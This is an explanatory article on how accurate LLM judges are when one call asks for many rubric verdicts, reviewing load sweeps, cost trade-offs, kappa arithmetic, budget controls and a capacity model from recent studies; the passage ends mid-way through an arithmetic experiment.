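# How reliable are LLM judges that return many verdicts in one call?

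## What does it mean to ask an LLM judge for many verdicts at once?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to evaluate something, usually another model's output. Researchers use LLM judges for work that a program can't check against an answer key, such as essays, legal memos, medical advice, and code meant to reproduce a scientific result. Human experts can grade such work, but slowly. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI agents that try to replicate machine-learning papers, grading by hand took experts tens of hours per paper. The judge's decisions become benchmark scores or rewards for training another model.

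Many LLM judges use a rubric, which is a list of requirements for the work being judged. Each requirement is a criterion, and the judge's decision on it is a verdict, in the simplest case "met" or "unmet". A call is one prompt to the model and one reply. The reply can contain a single verdict, or tens or hundreds of them, but verdicts returned together may not each be as good as a verdict the judge gives alone.

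### One report, five criteria

Suppose that a model has written a two-page report on a town's trial of free bus travel. The rubric asks whether the report (1) gives passenger numbers from before and during the trial, (2) states what the trial cost, (3) names a source for the cost, (4) mentions a limitation of the data and (5) makes a recommendation that the figures support. The judge's prompt contains the report, the five criteria and an instruction to reply in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. The reply might look like this:

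```
{"criterion": 1, "verdict": "MET",   "explanation": "Gives 41,000 trips before and 58,000 during the trial."}
{"criterion": 2, "verdict": "MET",   "explanation": "Puts the cost at 310,000 pounds."}
{"criterion": 3, "verdict": "UNMET", "explanation": "No source accompanies the cost figure."}
{"criterion": 4, "verdict": "MET",   "explanation": "Notes that the trial ran only in summer."}
{"criterion": 5, "verdict": "UNMET", "explanation": "Recommends a tram line, which the figures do not address."}
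```

Structured output is a reply in a fixed format. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that each draw on several cognitive skills, requires its judge to follow a schema, which specifies the exact fields the reply must contain, so that a program can always read the reply.

The program then turns the verdicts into a score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, which is the total weight of the criteria that the work meets divided by the sum of all positive weights. With equal weights, the bus report scores 3/5, or 0.6. If the judge had wrongly passed criterion 5, the score would be 0.8. If it had made two opposite mistakes, passing criterion 3 and failing criterion 4, the score would still be 0.6. A score can therefore be correct even when some of the verdicts are wrong. To find such errors, researchers compare each verdict with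 a reference label, which comes from human experts or sometimes from stronger models.

### Many criteria or many items

A single call can ask for many verdicts in two ways. It may apply many criteria to one piece of work, as with the bus report. Or it may include many items, meaning pieces of work that each need their own verdict, such as thirty students' answers to an exam question or two hundred comments that a moderator wants to sort. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) tried both in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, the most direct study of the subject. They asked for as many as 174 verdicts on one attempted replication of a paper, and in other experiments they put 64 code patches into one call.

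Decision load is the number of verdicts that one call must return. Judging one report on five criteria is a load of 5, judging thirty answers on one criterion is a load of 30, and judging thirty answers on five criteria is a load of 150. Criteria that appear in the prompt but don't need a verdict don't add to the load. The PaperBench judge is given the entire rubric as background but has to decide on only one criterion, so its load is one. A request for one overall mark out of 100 also has a load of one, however many qualities the mark should reflect.

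The two kinds of call change differently as the load rises. An extra criterion for the bus report adds a line to the prompt but does not change the evidence, which is the material the judge must read to decide. An extra student's answer adds evidence, so the prompt grows with the load, and if accuracy falls it is harder to tell whether the longer prompt or the higher load caused it. A good impression of the report's prose may also influence the verdict on its figures, while a strong student answer may make another look weak by comparison. The judge in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) scores a piece of feedback on six criteria in one call, so the first risk remains, but each piece gets its own call to limit contamination between pieces.

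When the criteria all concern one piece of work, a holistic call returns a verdict on every criterion. (Teachers use "holistic" differently, for a rubric that yields only an overall mark.) A single-verdict call returns exactly one verdict. Sharding usually lies between the two. It splits the criteria into groups and gives each group its own call, with the full evidence in every call. The group size is the number of criteria in each call, so twenty criteria in groups of four make five calls.

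### Current practice

Practice differs on whether to ask for many verdicts in one call. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source framework that by default sends each criterion in a separate call. This is meant to avoid what they call criterion conflation, where a judge that considers several qualities together tends to mix them up. The framework's standard prompt contains one criterion and the work, and tells the judge to assess that criterion independently of the work's overall quality. The judge answers MET, UNMET or CANNOT_ASSESS, the last for cases such as a missing attachment, and adds a one- or two-sentence explanation that cites the text. A panel of three judges using a rubric of ten criteria therefore needs thirty calls, which the framework runs in parallel.

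Zhang and colleagues call this arrangement "independent evaluation", as opposed to "batched evaluation", and say it is common for open-ended tasks. PaperBench uses it, with a judge that separately grades each of the 8,316 criteria in its rubrics for 20 papers.

Other pipelines send the whole rubric. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, gives its judge the question, the answer and the list of criteria. The judge returns a true-or-false verdict on each criterion, with a brief justification. The judge in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, scores a solution on ten dimensions, including the correctness of the result and the terminology.

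The LLM Data Company's Python library *Rubric* has one grader that makes a separate call for each criterion and another that makes a single call for all of them. Both compute the score with the same formula. A user can save money by switching to the single-call grader and still get a list of verdicts and a score between 0 and 1, but the shared format is not evidence that the verdicts are equally good.

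In *GIM*, rubric authors aim for independent criteria, meaning that the score on one does not depend on the others. Even with such criteria, one verdict may still influence the next when a judge decides on them together.

### Why cost favours large calls

A holistic call sends the evidence once, while single-verdict calls send it again for every criterion. When the evidence is long, these repeats soon make up most of the prompt text. Starace and colleagues estimate that grading one submission costs about $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, which rereads the paper, the rubric and up to ten of the submission's files for each criterion. The rubrics average about 416 criteria, so one verdict costs only about 16 cents, but the $66 is spent again on every submission in a benchmark. Grouping criteria reduces the repetition. When Akinwande and colleagues put 32 criteria into each call, they used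 about one twenty-third as many input tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and price text) as with single-verdict calls.

The saving is much smaller when the evidence is short. In a later paper, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three inexpensive LLM judges on the same 1,021 pieces of work, both with whole rubrics and with one criterion at a time. Judging one criterion at a time took 5,003 requests, nearly five times as many, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. The researchers think the main reason is that providers also charge for the text a model writes, and a judge writes a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way. That text made up most of the bill. Two of the three judges also benefited from prompt caching, a discount on an opening that many prompts share. With GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's model in the comparison,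 the discount covered about 80% of the input tokens in the one-criterion runs. It applied to the standard instructions and hardly ever to the work itself, because the framework put the criterion before the work and the prompts diverged there.

These ratios are a poor guide to contracts or code repositories, because on seven of the nine test sets no piece of work was longer than 1,114 words. The gap also tended to widen as rubrics grew. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, judging one criterion at a time cost 1.33 times as much where pieces of work averaged two criteria, and 2.47 times as much where they averaged ten. The savings from a larger call depend on the length of the evidence, the number of criteria and the price of the judge's output.

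### Kappa

The simplest measure of a judge is raw agreement, the share of its verdicts that match the reference labels. Raw agreement flatters a judge, because some matches come by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected from a judge that gives the same number of "met" verdicts but assigns them at random. If a work meets 50 of 100 criteria and a judge picks 50 at random to mark as met, about 25 of its "met" verdicts and about 25 of its "unmet" verdicts will be correct, so chance agreement is 0.50. A judge with 80% raw agreement then has a kappa of (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, and one with 90% has a kappa of (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In this balanced case, a difference of 0.10 in kappa corresponds to five verdicts in 100.

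The conversion between raw agreement and kappa changes when the labels are lopsided. If the work meets 90 of the 100 criteria, a judge that marks everything as met reaches 90% raw agreement, but chance agreement is also 90%, so its kappa is 0. A judge that marks 90 criteria as met and agrees with the labels on 90 of the 100 has a chance agreement of 82% and a kappa of 0.44. Akinwande and colleagues report kappa for their grading experiments because the share of met criteria varies in them. That variation also means that the same kappa on two datasets can reflect different numbers of errors.

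A kappa of 1 can also be an unrealistic target, because human raters disagree with each other. For criteria with ordered levels, such as marks from 1 to 5, researchers use a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Rao and Callison-Burch compared each human rater with the average of the other raters on six sets of essays, dialogues and answers, and got weighted kappas between 0.29 and 0.52. A judge that scored 0.50 against such labels might be doing about as well as a person.

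Kappa does not show whether a judge tends to over-reject (mark met criteria as unmet) or over-accept (mark unmet criteria as met). Over-rejection lowers the true-positive rate, which is the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met. Over-acceptance lowers the true-negative rate, which is the share of unmet criteria that the judge marks as unmet.

### What "limited attention" means

Akinwande and colleagues attribute the effect of decision load to limited attention. On their account, a judge can do only so much checking in one call and has to spread it over all the verdicts. It can compare every criterion with the evidence up to some number of verdicts, but beyond that it checks only some criteria and settles the rest on weaker grounds. This is a hypothesis, which they also express as a simple mathematical model. They infer it from the judge's behaviour, specifically from how its agreement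 with the reference labels changes with the load and the computing budget. "Attention" here means the judge's capacity for checking, not the attention mechanism in transformers, the network design behind current language models, in which each token takes in a weighted mix of information from other tokens.

The amount of reasoning a judge writes before it answers is a rough indication of how much checking it does. In the cost comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, Luna wrote about 100 tokens of reasoning per verdict when it judged one criterion at a time and about 50 when it judged whole rubrics. For Gemini the figure fell from roughly 600 to 390, and for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 790 to 520. These drops could mean that each verdict gets less checking in a larger call, or that the judge works through the text once for the whole rubric instead of repeating itself for every criterion. Token counts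 alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the case for limited attention has to rest on whether the verdicts get worse.

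## Does accuracy fall as the number of criteria per call rises?

Accuracy falls as the number of criteria per call rises in most published comparisons, although the size of the fall varies widely and several of the curves are too noisy to show where it begins. The best evidence comes from the load sweeps of Akinwande and colleagues. In a load sweep, researchers give the judge the same document every time, vary the number of criteria in each call and compare the verdicts with expert labels. Because the document doesn't change, its length can't explain a drop in accuracy.

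### Up to 116 criteria on one submission

The main sweep uses JudgeEval, the part of PaperBench in which human experts graded attempts to replicate papers. A PaperBench rubric is a tree that divides a broad goal, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, into ever smaller parts, ending in single pass-or-fail requirements called leaves. Starace and colleagues kept dividing until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf in less than 15 minutes. A leaf may require that the code appear to implement a method correctly, that a certain experiment ran, or that its results match those in the paper.

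Akinwande and colleagues tested a judge on one attempt to replicate *Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, a paper on language models, using its 116 leaf criteria. They included up to 60,000 tokens of the submission in every prompt. They drew six sets each of 8, 16, 32 and 64 criteria, and also used the full 116. The judge decided each set in a single call and again in several calls with fewer criteria each. They told it to decide every criterion on its own merits, and it returned only "yes" or "no" for each.

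Two of the judges were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Opus is the stronger model. In the runs below, the smaller calls contained one criterion each for Opus and four each for Sonnet. The figures are kappas, which measure agreement with the expert grades.

| Criteria in the set | Opus, holistic | Opus, one per call | Sonnet, holistic | Sonnet, four per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
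| 8 | 0.631 | 0.748 | – | – |
| 16 | 0.671 | 0.731 | 0.772 | 0.650 |
| 32 | 0.569 | 0.757 | 0.729 | 0.807 |
| 64 | 0.599 | 0.746 | 0.586 | 0.753 |
| 116 | 0.604 | 0.789 | 0.553 | 0.737 |

At 116 criteria, Opus has a kappa of 0.604 in a holistic call and 0.789 when it judges one criterion at a time. The paper does not give the share of criteria that the submission meets, so converting these scores into error counts requires an assumption. If the experts and the judge each marked half the criteria as met, chance agreement is 0.50 and the share of wrong verdicts is (1 − kappa) × 0.50. That gives about 23 wrong verdicts out of 116 for the holistic call and about 12 for the single-verdict calls. If they each marked 80% as met, the counts would be about 15 and 8. In both cases, the holistic call makes nearly twice as many errors.

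Opus does much worse when it returns many verdicts in one call than when it returns one, but the evidence that it gets steadily worse as the list grows is much weaker. Its holistic kappa is only 0.027 lower at 116 criteria than at 8, and it is lowest at 32. At 8 criteria, holistic kappa is already 0.117 below single-verdict kappa, nearly two thirds of the 0.185 gap at 116. The gap is wider at 116 partly because single-verdict kappa is 0.041 higher there than at 8. The number of criteria per call can't explain that rise, because single-verdict calls always contain one criterion. The most likely reason is that some sets happened to contain easier criteria than others.

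The small sets are especially noisy. Six sets of 8 criteria yield 48 verdicts, so with balanced labels one changed verdict moves kappa by about 0.04. In a second Opus run, which started at 16 criteria, holistic kappa declined gently and then levelled off, with values of 0.671, 0.638, 0.618 and 0.619. But the two runs differ by 0.069 at 32 criteria, at least as much as kappa fell in either run between 16 and 116, so the decline could be variation between runs.

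The figures for the full set are easier to interpret because every condition covers the same 116 criteria. Opus's agreement with the experts falls as calls get larger, from 0.789 with one criterion per call to 0.743 with four, and to 0.604 and 0.619 in the two runs with all of them together. The result at 8 criteria suggests that much of the loss has already occurred by that size, but this rests on 48 verdicts, and the sweep has no holistic call smaller than 8.

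Sonnet's curve looks more like what the limited-attention account predicts. Its holistic kappa falls from 0.772 at 16 criteria to 0.553 at 116. If the labels were balanced, those kappas would correspond to error rates of about 11% and 22%. At 16 criteria, the holistic call's kappa is 0.122 higher than that of groups of four, or about six verdicts out of 96. Groups of four lead by 0.078 at 32 criteria, and by 0.167 and 0.184 at the next two sizes.

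Some of Sonnet's decline probably has a cause other than the number of criteria per call. Between 32 and 116 criteria, the holistic calls lose 0.176, but groups of four also lose 0.070, even though each call still holds four criteria. If the larger sets contained harder criteria, that would explain roughly 0.07 of the holistic decline and leave about 0.1 for the number of criteria per call. The smallest call is also not always the best one. In another Sonnet run on this submission, groups of 32 agreed with the experts better than single-verdict calls did.

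The conditions also differ in how much the judge can write. Each call was limited to 1,500 output tokens. A single-verdict call could use all of them on one criterion, while a call with 116 criteria had about 13 tokens per verdict, barely more than the answer itself takes up. The full-budget control is meant to separate this difference from the effect of the number of criteria per call.

Akinwande and colleagues pool the five loads and report that single-verdict calls raise Opus's kappa by 0.162, with a 95% interval of 0.135 to 0.187. All the verdicts concern one submission, so the interval doesn't measure how much the advantage would vary from one submission to the next.

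The sweep also counts every leaf equally, whereas PaperBench weights criteria by importance. A kappa of 0.604 therefore doesn't show how far off the submission's replication score would be, because the errors might fall mainly on minor criteria.

### A submission on which the judge does badly at every load

The researchers repeated the sweep, using 174 leaves and Sonnet as the judge, on an attempt to replicate *All-in-one simulation-based inference*, a paper on probabilistic methods.

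| Criteria in the set | Holistic | One per call |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.065 | 0.137 |
| 16 | 0.120 | 0.166 |
| 32 | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| 64 | 0.060 | 0.177 |
| 174 | 0.046 | 0.165 |

The difference between the two conditions is within the noise at 8 and 16 criteria, and there is none at 32. Single-verdict calls are clearly ahead at 64 and 174, by about 0.12 in kappa at both. (The paper reports a margin of 0.140 at 174, but that is over the full-budget control. The two kappas in the table differ by 0.119.) Akinwande and colleagues consider this a replication of their first result, and the direction is the same at high load.

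But agreement is poor throughout. With balanced labels, a kappa of 0.165 means that about 58% of the verdicts are right, compared with 50% for guessing. The holistic call at 174 criteria gets about 52%. Sonnet is too inaccurate to grade this submission in either mode, which the difference between the modes alone would not show.

Akinwande and colleagues describe the submission as having low recoverability, meaning that the evidence often doesn't let a judge establish whether a criterion is met. If that is right, putting fewer criteria in each call can fix only the errors that come from having too much to check, because the evidence would often be insufficient even if the judge checked one criterion at a time.

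### Legal work and long contracts

The second set of expert labels comes from practising lawyers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) released 30 tasks in *JudgmentBench* of the kind large commercial law firms handle, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour or drafting questions for prospective jurors. Each task has its own rubric, with points for structure, style and substance and deductions for faults such as invented facts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the responses, and the lawyers graded them.

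Akinwande and colleagues used the 13 tasks that had at least twelve yes-or-no criteria and a source contract in readable text. They counted a criterion as met if most of the lawyers who graded it gave full points, and they dropped ties. Like the lawyers, the judge received the entire contract, whereas the benchmark's automatic grader uses extracts. The median contract is 34,000 tokens long, or roughly 25,000 words, and the longest is 183,000 tokens. The judge received between 4 and 20 criteria per call.

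| Criteria per call | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.672 | 0.495 |
| 8 | 0.656 | 0.490 |
| 12 | 0.685 | 0.309 |
| 16 | 0.625 | 0.384 |
| 20 | 0.538 | 0.348 |

Both judges agree less with the lawyers when they grade 20 criteria per call than when they grade 4. With balanced labels, Opus would get about 3.3 of every 20 verdicts wrong at 4 criteria per call and about 4.6 at 20. Sonnet would get about 5 and 6.5 wrong.

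The decline starts at different points for Opus and Sonnet. Opus does best with 12 criteria, and the evidence of its decline comes from the two largest loads. Sonnet drops sharply between 8 and 12 criteria, then recovers somewhat. On PaperBench, Opus's holistic kappa barely changed between 8 and 116 criteria. A judge can apparently handle a given number of criteria with one kind of evidence but not with another. Some of the contracts are longer than the PaperBench prompts could be, and legal criteria may require the judge to connect clauses that are far apart.

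The legal curve may also mix the effect of load with a change of tasks. A task needed twelve suitable criteria to qualify, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 13 tasks have 20. If some have fewer, the last points on the curve come from fewer tasks, which could be harder for other reasons.

Comparing whole rubrics avoids this problem because both conditions cover the same criteria. Judging criteria in groups of four raised Opus's kappa from 0.612 to 0.655 and Sonnet's from 0.531 to 0.611. The 95% intervals for these gains over the 13 tasks only just exclude zero (0.004 to 0.091 for Opus and 0.009 to 0.148 for Sonnet). Sonnet improved on eight of the 13 tasks, and its largest gain, 0.27, was on the task with the longest contract.

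These whole-rubric figures seem inconsistent with the curve. Sonnet's holistic kappa, from calls with at least twelve criteria each, is 0.531, which is higher than its 0.495 with only four criteria per call in the load sweep. The two analyses presumably use different samples of the work or the criteria, so the paired gains from sharding are more dependable than the exact shape of the curve.

It is also unclear how well the lawyers' marks measure quality. Yang and colleagues had the model write each piece of work at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers' rubric scores matched the intended order poorly, with a mean rank correlation of 0.150, compared with 0.908 for their direct comparisons of two pieces. A lawyer can still be right about whether a memo contains a particular clause, so the marks remain usable as labels for single criteria. But a judge that agrees with them more closely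 hasn't necessarily become better at recognising good legal work.

### One criterion or the whole rubric

Zhang and colleagues compared only two arrangements, one criterion per call and the whole rubric in a single call, so their results don't show how accuracy changes between the two. But their study covers much smaller judges and also measures the effects on training. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with about 3 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B, with about 20 billion. They graded answers to open-ended medical and scientific questions from two small models in training, which makes eight settings (two judges, two trained models, two subjects).

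To measure accuracy, the researchers had each judge grade a fixed set of answers with and without batching the criteria. Batching lowered accuracy in seven of the eight settings. When the researchers asked a judge the same question five times, its verdicts agreed less often under batching, again in seven settings. In six settings, batched verdicts were more likely to change when the prompt asked for a slightly stricter or more lenient reading of the evidence.

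The small judge over-accepted in batched calls, recognising more of the met criteria but also passing more of the unmet ones. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. The small judge's explanations also supported its verdicts less often, according to a larger model that checked them for consistency. GPT-OSS-20B's results on this check were mixed.

The effect of batching also depended on a criterion's position in the rubric. Zhang and colleagues divided each rubric into five equal stretches and compared how often the judge answered "true" in each, with and without batching. With the small judge, batching raised the rate in every stretch, but considerably more in the early and middle stretches than near the end. Easy criteria at the top of the rubric would not by themselves produce this pattern, because each stretch was compared with itself. The pattern also isn't what one would expect from a judge that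 works carefully through the first criteria and then runs out of capacity, since such a judge should change most near the end.

The prompts may explain part of the shift towards "true". The single-criterion prompt contains three worked examples, and the right answer in all three is "false". The batched prompt replaces them with a sample reply containing three verdicts, two of them "true". A model of this size may well imitate these examples. Because the wording and the number of criteria changed together, the study doesn't show that the extra criteria caused the whole difference.

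The reference labels raise a similar doubt. They are majority votes of three stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and no human labelled the answers. Zhang and colleagues don't state whether those models judged one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once. If they judged one criterion per call, perhaps with the same prompt as the independent condition, the labels would share any biases that setup encourages, and the batched verdicts would look less accurate than they are. This problem doesn't affect the fall in repeatability, which doesn't depend on the labels.

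### Effects on training

Zhang and colleagues also used the verdicts as rewards. Their training method, GRPO, has the model write eight answers to each question, converts the judge's verdicts on each answer into a reward, and shifts the model towards the answers that scored above the rest of the group. If all eight answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

Batching made ties between pairs of answers more common in seven of eight settings, and groups with eight identical rewards more common in all eight. Most of the changes were small. In medicine, for example, the share of tied pairs never rose by more than about three and a half percentage points. The exception was the small judge on scientific questions, where the share of tied pairs rose from 32.5% to 57.0% for one trained model and from 26.3% to 63.6% for the other. The share of groups with identical rewards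 rose from 4.7% to 25.3% and from 2.6% to 33.8%, so up to about a third of the questions gave the model nothing to learn from. A judge that passes too many criteria could cause this by pushing most answers towards the top score. The trained models may also have contributed, because the figures come from separate training runs with different answers.

Training on batched verdicts instead of independent ones made the finished models only slightly worse. A separate grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the models on four test sets, which gives 16 comparisons between the two kinds of training. The batched version scored higher in 6 and lower in 10. A fair coin would favour independent verdicts at least that strongly about 23% of the time, so the count is weak evidence of a difference. The sizes of the gaps are more informative, because on a scale from 0 to 1 the batched version never led by more than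 0.006 but trailed by as much as 0.039. The largest deficits occurred with the small judge, as the accuracy results would suggest.

Another test used a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both as the judge and as the model in training. Each arrangement did better on two of the four test sets. This fits Zhang and colleagues' broader conclusion that better verdicts don't reliably produce better models after training. Batching may do little harm when a judge is used only to provide rewards, especially if the judge is capable, but the risk is greater when each verdict needs to be right.

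### Evidence from smaller rubrics and overall scores

Other work supports this less directly. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes an earlier study of essay scoring and instruction following in which judges tended to agree more closely with human raters when each criterion had its own call. Representative examples and added context also improved agreement, while more complex rubrics reduced it.

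Putting several criteria in one call may matter less when rubrics are short. Rao and Callison-Burch compared LLM judges with decision models, which are cheaper classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Each piece of work had about five criteria on average. Giving the LLM judges a whole rubric per call instead of one criterion changed individual figures but not the main conclusion. This is only indirect evidence about accuracy, because the LLM judges could have become somewhat less accurate without changing how they compared with the decision models.

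*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), found no consistent benefit from grading by a list of items. They tested five grading methods on essays, biology answers and attempts to make models produce harmful content. The simplest method, a single rubric, was the most accurate overall, though a list of items sometimes helped with small models or long lists of criteria. They measured the distance between the judge's score and the experts' score for a whole piece of work, so opposite errors on single criteria can cancel out.

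## Is the cause the number of verdicts or too little computation?

A judge has less room to reason about each verdict in a holistic call than in a single-verdict call, so the loss of accuracy has two possible causes. One is the number of verdicts itself, as in the limited-attention account. The other is too little computation, which for a language model mostly means too little text written before it answers. For example, a model is more likely to multiply 47 by 38 correctly if it has room to write out the steps than if it must answer immediately.

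The remedy depends on the cause. If the judge does too little computation, letting it write more in the same call should restore its accuracy, and this would cost far less than resending a long submission for every criterion. If the number of verdicts is the problem, each call has to ask for fewer of them.

### The four arms

Akinwande and colleagues try to separate the two causes by running four versions (arms) of the experiment with the same judge and evidence. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria, an ordinary call may produce 1,500 output tokens, and sharding splits the criteria into five groups.

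| Arm | Calls | Verdicts per call | Total allowance | Allowance per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 1 | 20 | 1,500 | 75 |
| Full-budget | 1 | 20 | 7,500 | 375 |
| Pooled opinions | 5 | 20 | 7,500 | 375, in five portions of 75 |
| Sharded | 5 | 4 | 7,500 | 375 |

The full-budget call has a larger allowance than the holistic call and, in grading, an added instruction to work step by step. The sharded calls lack that instruction. The full-budget call has the same allowance as the sharded calls, both in total and per criterion, but a higher load. If sharding still does better, the higher load is the likely reason, unless the instruction does harm. In the pooled-opinions arm, each of the five calls judges all 20 criteria, and a program combines the five verdicts on each criterion. Repeated verdicts can average out random errors, so this arm tests whether sharding helps merely because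 it makes more calls.

Akinwande and colleagues define the pooled-opinions arm but report no result for it. The closest result is from a run in which Sonnet 4.6 judged the same groups of four criteria several times and the majority decided, which raised kappa only from 0.738 to 0.750. Repetition apparently adds little when groups are already small, but it could help more with holistic calls, which make more errors.

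### Results with a larger budget

The main full-budget results come from Opus 4.8 and the PaperBench submission with 116 criteria. The last column shows the full-budget call's output limit divided by the number of criteria.

| Criteria in the set | Full-budget kappa | Change from holistic | Deficit against one per call | Output limit per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.708 | +0.077 | 0.040 | 308 |
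| 16 | 0.691 | +0.020 | 0.040 | 214 |
| 32 | 0.636 | +0.067 | 0.121 | 167 |
| 64 | 0.632 | +0.033 | 0.114 | 125 |
| 116 | 0.598 | −0.006 | 0.191 | 69 |

At 116 criteria, the full-budget call reaches a kappa of 0.598, compared with 0.789 for single-verdict calls, and does no better than the ordinary holistic call. At 8 criteria, it closes about two thirds of the gap between the holistic call and single-verdict calls. Pooled over the five loads, single-verdict calls score 0.142 higher than the full-budget call (95% interval 0.107 to 0.178). The plain average of the five deficits is about 0.10, and the pooled figure is presumably higher because the larger sets contribute more verdicts.

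The full-budget call helps other judges to very different degrees. On the same submission, Opus 4.6 has a kappa of 0.68 in holistic calls, 0.75 with the full budget and 0.79 with sharding, so the full budget closes nearly two thirds of the gap between holistic calls and sharding. For Sonnet 4.6, the figures are 0.59, 0.65 and 0.75. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Anthropic models in the study, hardly gains from the full budget, with figures of 0.34, 0.35 and 0.42.

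Sharding's advantage over the full-budget call is much smaller on the legal tasks. For Opus 4.8 it is 0.027, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.052 over the 13 tasks. For Sonnet it is 0.039, but the interval is −0.033 to 0.111, and Akinwande and colleagues call this result only suggestive.

They also used ROBoto2, a dataset in which experts answered 22 questions about the risk of bias in each clinical trial. Haiku's kappa is 0.340 in both the holistic call and the full-budget call, but 0.416 with one question per call. Opus 4.8 shows the opposite pattern. Its full-budget call beats groups of four by 0.053, so a larger budget for one call helps that judge more than splitting the questions into smaller calls.

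### Were the budgets equal?

Akinwande and colleagues state that the full-budget and sharded arms spend the same total budget and the same budget per decision. Their design defines the arms this way, and in code verification they can match the budgets exactly because they count the judge's tool calls. In the PaperBench experiments, however, the output limits are far from equal.

The limit for a full-budget call on K criteria is min(8000, 1500 + 120K) tokens. For 116 criteria, 1500 + 120K is 15,420, so the limit is 8,000, or about 69 tokens per criterion. Each single-verdict call may use 1,500 tokens, so 116 of them may use 174,000, nearly 22 times as many as the full-budget call. The control also does not hold the allowance per criterion constant as the number of criteria rises. The allowance falls from 308 tokens to 69 while kappa falls from 0.708 to 0.598, so either the larger number of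 criteria or the smaller allowance could explain the decline in kappa.

The second PaperBench submission strengthens this concern. Sonnet's full-budget kappa is identical to its single-verdict kappa with 8 and 16 criteria, and higher with 32 (0.211 against 0.166). It is lower only with 64 criteria (0.096 against 0.177) and 174 (0.025 against 0.165), both above the 55 criteria at which the 8,000-token limit takes effect. But on the first submission, Opus is already 0.121 behind with 32 criteria, when it has 167 tokens for each. That is enough for several sentences, so a shortage of space is a less convincing explanation there.

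These figures are limits, and a judge may use much less. A yes-or-no verdict in the required format takes perhaps a dozen tokens, so if Opus wrote nothing else, its 116 single-verdict calls produced around 1,400 tokens in total. The full-budget call, in which the judge must state a check for every criterion, may well have produced several times as many. The judge would then have done worse despite writing more, which would be good evidence that too little computation wasn't the cause. If Opus instead reasoned at length before each single verdict, the comparison favoured sharding. Akinwande and colleagues give input-token counts for some runs but no output counts, so we can't rule out either possibility. They write that they kept usage records, which should show how much Opus wrote in each case.

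They also report that a larger token allowance alone changes kappa by at most 0.04. This doesn't show that more computation is useless, because an allowance affects the judge only if the judge reaches it or the prompt states it. A judge that returns a list of yes-or-no answers will stop after the last one, however many tokens remain.

The arms also differ in the step-by-step instruction, which tells the judge to work through the criteria one at a time, state each check before the verdict, and not "skim or batch". Akinwande and colleagues identify this instruction as the active component of the control and note that it helps on some datasets and hurts on others. The full-budget and single-verdict calls therefore differ in number of criteria, token limit and wording. A cleaner test would use the same instruction in both and allow the same number of tokens per criterion. To match calls that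 judge four criteria with a limit of 1,500 tokens, a single call on 116 criteria would need a limit of 43,500.

The PaperBench results show that, when the list is long, allowing the judge more computation and telling it to check everything is a poor substitute for splitting the list into smaller calls. They don't establish that asking for more verdicts per call lowers accuracy when computation is equal.

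### The capacity model

Akinwande and colleagues express the limited-attention account as a formula for the probability that a judge detects a failure, meaning that it marks an unmet criterion as unmet:

```
Pr(failure detected) = ρ × g(b/n) × h(n)
```

- n is the decision load, and b is the budget of the call, so b/n is the budget per verdict.
- ρ (rho) is recoverability, the probability that the evidence can expose the failure at all. It can differ from one criterion to the next.
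- g is the effect of the budget per verdict. It rises or stays level as that budget grows.
- h is the effect of the load. It stays close to 1 up to a capacity, n*, and falls beyond it. Stronger judges have a higher n*.

If ρ is 0.9, g is 0.8 and the judge is within its capacity, so that h is 1, it detects 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 72% of failures. If a longer list cuts h to 0.5, detection drops to 36%. Raising the budget enough to bring g to 1 increases detection only to 45%, because h is still 0.5. Splitting the list into smaller calls, with the original budget per verdict, restores h to 1 and detection to 72%. If ρ is low, as it may be for the second PaperBench submission, neither a larger budget nor smaller calls will help much.

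In the PaperBench runs, however, single-verdict calls have both a higher limit per verdict and a lower load, so under the formula they could do better through g even if h were 1 at every load. The formula also covers only unmet criteria. A judge that rejected everything would detect every failure, but the formula has no term for the met criteria it would wrongly reject. Kappa, which the researchers use to test the model, counts both missed failures and wrong rejections.

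The model doesn't predict the value of n*, and a judge may not have just one. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured something similar for GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, by giving it rules for replacing words in meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Capacity in that experiment depended on how much work the rules created as well as how many there were.

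### The arithmetic experiment

Akinwande and colleagues tested the formula on arithmetic, where the correct verdict is certain and there is no long document to search. They gave Haiku 4.5 lists of two-digit multiplications, half of them with slightly wrong products, and asked it to judge each one. They varied the number of multiplications per call and the token budget for each. These are the kappas:

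| Tokens per multiplication | 8 per call | 16 per call | 32 per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.645 | 0.576 | 0.516 |
| 32 | 0.719 | 0.612 | 0.494 |
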